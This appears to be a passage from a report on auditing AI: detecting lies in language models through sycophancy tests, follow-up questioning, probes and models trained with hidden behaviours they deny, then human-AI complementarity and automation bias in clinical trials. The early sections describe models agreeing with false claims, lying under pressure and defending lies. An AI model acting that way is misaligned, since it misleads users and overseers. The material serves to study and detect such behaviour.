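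Gemini 2.5 Flash had correctly sorted 94% of its own film statements, excluding "I don't know" answers, but it agreed with the false scenes 58.7% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model sorted 92% correctly and agreed with 64.6% of the false scenes. GPT-5 agreed with 13.3% and Grok 4 with 11.2%, while Claude Opus 4 rarely agreed. The three best sorters scored only a few points higher than the two worst in the neutral step, so that step alone would not have shown how differently the models behave with a mistaken user.

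A simpler experiment shows why the neutral step is still necessary. Dutta and colleagues asked each model about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in films, only about 12% of which contain one. GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 46% of the films, and in 68% after the user insisted. By comparison, it confirmed 13.3% of the false scenes it had written itself. A model that invents a false plot twist probably knows the plot, but it may not know every line of dialogue, so the Hitler result mixes ignorance with a tendency to agree.

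HAUNT can record a failure when a model has corrected its own mistake. This happens if the model wrongly labels a real scene as false and later agrees with the user that it happened. An auditor can avoid this by having people check a sample of the "false" statements and counting only those that are false and that the model rejected when asked neutrally.

### Asking the model about its own answer

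Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification", which means asking a model follow-up questions about misleading answers. Suppose a letting agent's chatbot states that a flat "has not flooded since 2024", when it had flooded every winter until then. An auditor can ask the chatbot whether an independent surveyor with access to the records would call that answer misleading. If the chatbot says yes, it reveals the problem, and if it says no, it has stated a falsehood that an examiner can mark.

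The technique relies on the model answering the second question more truthfully than the first. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that this can happen. They followed GPT-4o's answers in MASK with a question designed to take it out of the role that had created the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that censor certain subjects and found that asking a model to classify its own response was also a strong way to detect lies.

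When asked whether its earlier answer was misleading, a model that stays in its role may defend the falsehood. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) found that, after lying, models often defended the lie when questioned, so it tried to detect lies from their answers to unrelated questions. An auditor should ask the follow-up question both in the same conversation, as a user would, and in a new one without the original instructions. The auditor should also ask about fair answers, because a model that calls every answer misleading would appear to catch every deception.

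### Training a probe to detect lies

A probe reads the network's internal numbers, as in the work on confidence, so it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

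The model generated a response to each version. The researchers recorded the internal numbers at one layer of the network and averaged them over the response. They then fitted a formula that separates the honest responses from the dishonest ones:

P(honest) = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of averaged internal numbers, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. If a model had only two internal numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and *b* = −0.5, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability would be 0.82. A real model has thousands of these numbers. The probe is called linear because it only multiplies the numbers by their weights and adds the results and the constant before converting the total into a probability.

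Training a probe requires access to the model's internals, examples with reliable labels, and a choice of layer. A probe trained on one model generally won't work on another.

Herbster and colleagues used their formula to change behaviour rather than to detect lies, and raised MASK scores by pushing the internal numbers in the honest direction. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports that spreading the push over many layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty on MASK from 20.8% to 38.0%. The 20.8% starting point is close to the share of honest answers that Ren and colleagues found for this model, 18.8%, and far from its official score of 76.5%. Pushing at a single layer lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's honesty from 27.0% to 24.4%. These experiments suggest that the directions affect honest behaviour, but not that they can reliably identify individual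 lies.

Probes have had mixed results as detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews comparisons between probes and monitors that read only a model's text. Probes did as well or better at several tasks, including detecting false answers to unsafe requests, but an AI agent that audited other models did no better with access to their internals. Different kinds of deception may leave different internal patterns, so a probe trained on one kind can miss another. An earlier study found probes ineffective on models with a hidden goal, but *Telling FIBS* reports highly effective probes in the same setting. A probe may therefore fail because its training data is poor or its formula is too simple, even if the internals contain a signal.

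False alarms can outnumber correct flags when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses are lies, a probe that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses will flag 90 lies and 495 honest responses, so about 15% of its flags will be correct. That may be good enough to choose which responses a person should read, but not to conclude that a flagged response is a lie.

### The shortage of known lies

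To measure those rates, researchers need responses they know to be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field has too few such examples, particularly of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

A model's false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum playing dead isn't reasoning about its predator. To distinguish reflex from deception, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and seeing how the model responds. For example, a tester could add that Alice already knows the right answer. If the model still gives the wrong one, it is more likely to be reacting to her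 name.

Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. A model told to play a dishonest salesman may be deceiving the customer, or it may be treating the conversation as fiction. Smith and colleagues raise this problem with an example from MASK, which builds the intention to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it in each response. The same doubt applies to probes. If every dishonest training example contains an instruction to deflect, the probe might learn to detect the instruction instead of the dishonesty. A tester could check for this by including cases where the model receives the instruction but tells the truth anyway.

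*Did you lie?* (2026) tries to label lies more reliably by training models to have a hidden behaviour, such as giving different responses to users they take to be women. The models describe the behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it when a user asks. This is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, although a chain of thought may not reflect the underlying computation. The study had to drop one model that did not lie consistently enough, and it did not train any models to evade the lie detectors. That case matters most if a developer uses a detector in training, because a model could then pass by changing its internal state while its statements remain false, as in strategic delusion.

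### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

Ren and colleagues' test, MASK, counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it without pressure and it fits the model's answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris and also give directions there when someone asks the way to the capital. If a model's answers don't fit together, MASK records no belief and therefore no lie. A critic may object that a language model can't lie because it has no beliefs, only probabilities for the next token, but Ren and colleagues reply that their test needs only this limited sense of "belief". Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as we would expect if the checks measure something real about what a model has learned.

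This reply is good enough for measuring whether pressure changes a model's statements about ordinary facts. If a chatbot consistently says that a hat blocks only UVB, except when it is trying to sell one, that is a problem for the customer whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

A stable answer is weaker evidence of what a model believes in two situations. First, the pressure prompt may change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts appear to do this, so a model could contradict its earlier answer and still be honest. Second, training may have shaped the neutral answer. A model that censors a subject may give the same false answer every time, even to neutral questions. MASK would record that answer as the model's belief and count the model as honest for repeating it under pressure. Where a developer has a reason to shape the answers, an auditor should therefore look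 for the missing knowledge in other ways, such as indirect questions or a probe.

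## Comparing decisions made with and without the model

An accurate model does not always improve people's decisions, as Bean and colleagues found with members of the public. To test whether a model helps, an auditor compares the decisions people make without it, the decisions it would make alone, and the decisions people make with it.

### What to record for each case

The audit needs four entries for every case: the person's first judgement, the model's advice, the final decision and the truth. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a sprained wrist, the model reports a fracture, the doctor changes her mind, and a later scan confirms the fracture. The first judgement was wrong, and the advice and final decision were right, which is one of eight possible patterns. If the hospital had stored only the final diagnosis, nobody could tell whether the model had corrected the doctor or agreed with her.

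The doctor has to record her first judgement before she sees the model's advice, because afterwards she may misremember what she thought. The correct answer has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as a biopsy or experts who haven't seen the advice. For some cases the correct answer never becomes known, which is mainly a problem once a system is in use.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that an auditor also has to record the interaction, including the rules for consulting the model and any judgements that changed during it. The model's version matters too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. If a clinic sends top-scoring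 scans to a second radiologist, the update changes which women get a second reading.

### Three study designs

In a before-and-after design, each person judges a case, sees the advice and then decides. This supplies all four entries for every case, but the final decision may differ from what the person would do in ordinary use, where the advice often appears immediately. Someone who has written down an answer may defend it, or may think harder about the case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, suggest asking for a judgement first to stop people accepting advice automatically, so this step may improve the decisions being measured. People also get a second look at the case, which could help them even without advice. An auditor can measure that effect by giving some people a second look and no advice.

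A crossover design has each person work both with and without the model, in separate sessions. Half start with the model and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The advice can appear immediately, as it would in ordinary use. If people see the same cases twice, the auditor has to wait long enough between sessions for them to forget their answers. Even then, people who start with the model may learn from it and do better later without it, which makes the model look less useful than it is. The answer someone gives alone on one day may also differ from the one they would have given alone on another. If a radiologist changes 5% of her verdicts whenever she rereads the same scans, some differences between the sessions will have nothing to do with the model.

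In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or cases by chance to one of the two conditions. Nobody has to judge a case twice, and the trial can take place in ordinary practice and follow patients for years. But researchers do not see how people would have decided the model-assisted cases on their own, so they can learn that average accuracy rose but not which decisions the model corrected and which it made wrong. If the same doctors work in both groups, they may also apply what they learn in one to the other.

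A before-and-after study is better for finding out why a system helps or fails, and a randomised trial is better for deciding whether to adopt it. Either should also report the model's results alone, which the auditor can often get by running the model on stored cases.

### A worked audit of 1,000 cases

Suppose a before-and-after study produces these results.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Cases |
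|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 620 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 70 |

The person alone was right in 72.5% of cases, the model alone in 82.5%, and the final decision in 81.5%. Always following whichever of the two was right would give 92.5%. That would require already knowing the truth, but it means the pair could gain up to 11 percentage points without either learning anything new.

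The final decision was right in 135 cases where the first judgement was wrong, and wrong in 45 where it was right. The gain over the person is therefore 90 cases, or 9.0 percentage points. If *g* is the share of cases gained and *l* the share lost, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)/*n*)

With *g* = 0.135, *l* = 0.045 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 2.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gain. Compared with the model alone, the final decisions were 1.0 point less accurate, with a margin of 2.3. They were right in 65 cases where the model was wrong, and wrong in 75 where it was right. We can't tell from this sample whether the pair is more or less accurate than the model alone. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,400 cases.

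The formula assumes the cases are independent. If ten doctors each judged 100 cases, the results would partly reflect those ten doctors' habits, and the true margins would probably be wider.

Judging the same cases with and without advice makes the comparison more precise. With two separate groups of 1,000 cases and the same accuracies, the margin of error on the nine-point gain would be 3.7 points instead of 2.6. A randomised trial would need about 2,000 cases in each group to match the precision of the before-and-after study.

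The person and the model disagreed in 300 cases, and the final decision was right in 190 of them. If the person had always accepted the model's advice, the decision would have been right in 200, slightly more than they achieved by choosing between the two answers. Evaluators need separate measures of whether people follow advice when it is right.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so for a screening programme the auditor should fill in one table for people who have the disease and another for those who don't.

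### What experiments have found

Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that people and a model together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in Nature Human Behaviour, tests for it across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses 370 results as effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

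| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
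| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only 34 results concerned creation, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the same kind of participants looked for fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust advice about it. A person made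 the final choice in over 95% of the systems they studied.

Using the higher-scoring of the person and the model as the baseline makes the combination look slightly worse than it is when their accuracies are close. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time and each judges a separate sample of 100 cases. Chance will usually put one ahead, and the higher score will average about 82%. A pair that is also right 80% of the time will then appear to lose about two points on average. An auditor can avoid this by using earlier data to choose the baseline.

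*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) extended the same researchers' earlier work to generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The shortfall therefore persists with generative AI, although the 54 experiments may not be typical of the rest.

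Dividing the task between person and AI was associated with better results than both baselines. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in 2024 they made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so new experiments are needed to test whether they cause these differences. The automated method could also have introduced errors. A second AI agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but it disagreed with 17% of the decisions on which papers to include, in cases where it could not open the full text.

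### The conditions for beating both

Campagner and colleagues derive exact conditions for complementarity from the eight patterns. Suppose the person never changes an answer that the model shares. The pair then beats the model only if the person overrules it rightly more often than wrongly, and beats the person only if the person switches to the model's answer rightly more often than wrongly. In the 1,000-case table, the second condition holds, with 130 right switches and 40 wrong ones, but the first fails, with 60 right overrulings and 70 wrong ones. The person also overturned ten shared answers, five rightly and five wrongly, which cancel out.

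They checked the conditions on seven clinical datasets, all from before-and-after studies. The last two columns show the number of times clinicians kept their own answer when the model's answer differed.

| | Clinicians | Model | Final | Rightly kept | Wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
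| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |

The first three studies achieved complementarity, and in all three the clinicians were at least as accurate as the model. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. The evidence is uneven, though. The largest gain came from a study with only 12 X-ray images, and five of the seven studies simulated the AI. In the small-bowel study, the final decision was half a point below the model, a difference within the margin of error.

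Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation, because clinicians in those studies who started with the right answer and saw wrong advice kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The clinicians lost more accuracy by keeping wrong answers when the advice was right, so warning them about the model's mistakes could have made the results worse.

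### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, radiologists used Transpara version 1.7 to help them read the scans. Its scores also determined how many radiologists read each scan, with one reading those scored 1 to 9 and two reading those scored 10.

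*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The counts come from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

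| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal, since the top of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with no change or a small increase, as well as with the 12% reduction that news reports described.

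The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If screening had missed them, some of the other additional cancers might have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

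MASAI tested whether a screening programme can drop the second reading for most women without missing more cancers. It can't show whether the radiologists and the software achieved complementarity, because in no group did the software decide alone. Its results may not hold elsewhere. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and that the economic analysis was still under way. England has since begun a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

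### Whether complementarity is the right standard

The case for complementarity is that when a person and a model together do worse than one of them alone, the other's work is wasted. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that most people expect a combined system to beat both, since otherwise they could just use the better one. Comparing the pair only with people alone can hide the loss. In the 1,000-case table, the pair scored nine points higher than people alone, but the model alone scored at least as well as the pair.

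Ferrario and colleagues accept complementarity as useful evidence of reliability but reject it as a standard on its own. One reason is that it is relative to how well the person and the model do separately. A person who is right 40% of the time and a model that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 50% together, while nobody can achieve it with a perfect model. A system could also lose complementarity as its decisions improve. In the colorectal study, the clinicians scored 77%, the model 73% and the final decisions 80%. If a new model scored 83% alone and raised the final decisions to 82%, patients would get better diagnoses, but the system would no longer be complementary.

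**Cost** can also outweigh a gain. Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain as

net gain = Δ − λ*c*

Here Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the two alone, *c* is the extra resources that working together requires, and λ is the reduction in error that an institution requires per unit of *c*. Suppose a pair prevents 25 errors in 1,000 cases but needs 33 extra hours of a specialist's time. If the hospital requires at least one prevented error per hour, the net gain is 25 − 33 = −8, and the collaboration isn't worth it. If it requires only half an error per hour, the net gain is 25 − 16.5 = 8.5. A system that fails the test can still be worth adopting if it saves resources. For example, a screening programme might adopt one that only matches current accuracy if it halves the reading time.

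Checking **fairness** requires separate results for each group. Suppose the person and the model, each working alone, are right 80% of the time in both a majority and a minority group. Together they are right for 85% of the 900 majority patients and 70% of the 100 minority patients. The pair achieves complementarity because its overall accuracy is 83.5%, but it is less accurate for minority patients than either the person or the model alone.

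Accountability can rule out using the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the human-AI system with people alone is appropriate where law, ethics or safety forbids full automation. They add that including a person may be worthwhile to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. But a person's sign-off provides little accountability if they approve whatever the model recommends.

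Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a compliance target, and the colorectal example supports this advice. A better test for adoption is whether final decisions improve on current practice, or match it at lower cost, without harming any group. The model-alone score still belongs in the audit, even where a person must decide, because it helps to show how that rule affects the number of errors. In the 1,000-case table, the rule adds an estimated ten errors, but the margin runs from 33 more errors to 13 fewer.

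## Measuring whether people follow advice when it is right

In the 1,000-case audit, the final decisions were right 81.5% of the time. A hospital can't work out what to fix from that figure alone. The person and the model disagreed in 300 cases, and the model was right in 200 of them. The table compares the audit with two imaginary hospitals that had the same first judgements and the same advice.

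| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right in the 300 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit | 130 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 190 |
| Hospital B | 190 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 190 |
| Hospital C | 90 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 190 |

All three reach 81.5% overall. Staff at hospital B accept nearly everything the model recommends. Staff at hospital C catch every mistake but reject more than half of the good advice. A warning about the model's errors might help at B, but at C it could only lead staff to reject more good advice.

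### The four outcomes and their ratios

An auditor tells these hospitals apart by sorting the disagreements into four outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses it. The counts come from the audit.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 60 |
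| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 70 |

Two ratios summarise the table:

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on the model/(correct reliance on the model + under-reliance) = 130/200 = 65%

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance/(correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 60/100 = 60%

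People who started out wrong followed right advice 65% of the time, and people who started out right resisted wrong advice 60% of the time. The 95% margins of error are about 7 and 10 percentage points, respectively, because each rate is based on only some of the 1,000 cases.

Someone who always recognised the right answer would score 100% on both ratios. Someone who switched to the model's answer at random 65% of the time would follow 65% of the right advice but resist only 35% of the wrong advice, so the two would add up to 100%. In the audit they add up to 125%, so people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

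The ratios leave out the other 700 cases, in which the first judgement and the advice were both right or both wrong. Von Felten and colleagues point out that when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or thought the same independently. But advice can do harm in these cases too. A doctor who suspects a sprained wrist might plan a scan to be sure, then cancel it when the model also reports a sprain. If the wrist is broken, the advice contributed to the error, but neither ratio counts it. A comparison group that reconsiders its first judgements without advice would help to reveal this harm.

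Advice can also help in ways that no reliance measure records. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that current evaluations often miss when AI helps clinicians. For example, a suggestion might prompt a doctor to order a useful test even if she rejects the diagnosis it offers.

Over-reliance looks rare when researchers measure it as a share of all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, of which 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. In the 1,000-case audit, over-reliance occurs in 4% of all cases but in 40% of the cases where it could occur.

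### How researchers measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed measure. Ten experiments used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older approach, which counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance and every wrong decision after right advice as under-reliance, regardless of the person's first judgement. The other two labelled all eight patterns of first judgement, advice and final decision. The audit gives very different results under the two common approaches.

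| | Older approach | Four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 110 of 175 (63%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Under-reliance | 75 of 825 (9%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

This hospital's staff trust the model far too much when measured by the older approach, but they make both mistakes at similar rates when measured by the four outcomes. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published "over-reliance rate" without its definition and the counts used to calculate it.

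Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance separately, but only eight measured under-reliance separately. Twenty used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on how reliance changes over time, or on generative AI, whose advice often can't be marked simply right or wrong.

Twenty of the experiments also asked people for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system. These answers are a poor substitute for recorded decisions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. From these ratings alone, a researcher could not have told which students the AI helped and which it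 harmed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the first descriptions of automation bias, or trusting automated advice too readily, to aviation. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

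Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

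In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of their recommendations contained errors, so the average understates the effect of each flawed recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

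The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. Some of those 28 points may come from doctors who gave up a right answer, and some from doctors who would have been wrong anyway and missed out on help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. That gap is also hard to interpret, because the cases the software got wrong may have been harder for people too.

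Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording first judgements. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, looked at a model's answer and its sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They followed correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%).

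These doctors made more errors through under-reliance than through the false reliance that the paper's title warns of. They rejected correct advice in 61 cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 17. The published counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. The 17 cases may still matter more if such a change does more harm than a missed correction, which depends on the diagnosis.

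People may follow one model's advice much more than another's even when both models make the same number of errors. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the British public to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each person judged 60 cases with each of two models, and the researchers chose the cases so that each model was right in 30 and wrong in 30. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, a flaw called class imbalance.

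| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 55% | 58% |
| Unbalanced model | 12% | 75% |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the second model's bias towards dengue and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. Yet when that model gave wrong advice, people still gave up a quarter of their right answers.

The experiment also looked for base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, although colds are more common. They chose dengue less often, as they should have. But participants who used the unbalanced model chose dengue more often as the session went on, even in their first judgements. The model's bias had spread to the answers that are counted as the person's own when calculating the ratios. An auditor can check for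 this by comparing early and late first judgements, or by including people who have never used the model.

### Remedies and where they have failed

A remedy can improve one ratio and worsen the other. Suppose that after a warning, people in the audit rejected wrong advice in 80 cases instead of 60, but followed right advice in only 100 cases instead of 130. They would avoid 20 errors but make 30 new ones, so an auditor should measure both ratios before and after any change.

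**Judging before seeing advice** has some support. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some doctors were susceptible to wrong suggestions, particularly when these appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. But the randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate* found no clear overall difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own (85%) and those who saw it afterwards (82%). On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so most of its advice was probably good, and keeping a first judgement would often have been a mistake. The result might reverse with a weaker model.

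**Showing confidence** has produced mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

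The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. It may also make the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors, and models that hadn't made those errors may have found them easy to spot. If several models make the same mistake on their own, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

Showing sources can help people accept good advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each source supported the model's answer.

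| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign support at random, and a doctor who already leaned towards the model's answer may have read its sources more favourably. The sources were still informative, since the model was right on 93% of the questions for which most doctors saw support and on 66% of the others. Removing sources would discard that information, so it makes more sense to check that each source supports the answer before displaying it.

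The effect of **explanations** depends heavily on their format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no model. A diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Radiologists gave the list's top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other formats.

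Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and the top entry was counted. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Two older studies cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) also give reason for caution. In one, visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased advice. In the other, explanations that contained errors made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

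The doctors in Pakistan were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. Professional experience seems to offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced radiology training had a strong protective effect, but the study had only about 20 residents, who judged written cases. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

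**Slowing the decision** usually means cognitive forcing, which is designing a system so that people have to think about a case instead of just accepting the advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with a positive effect, but they also found that researchers rarely measure whether people engage with the extra step. People weigh effort against what is at stake, so a busy reviewer may wait out a delay or type a token reason. An auditor should check whether the step changes decisions and how much time it takes.

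### Testing the checker with planted errors

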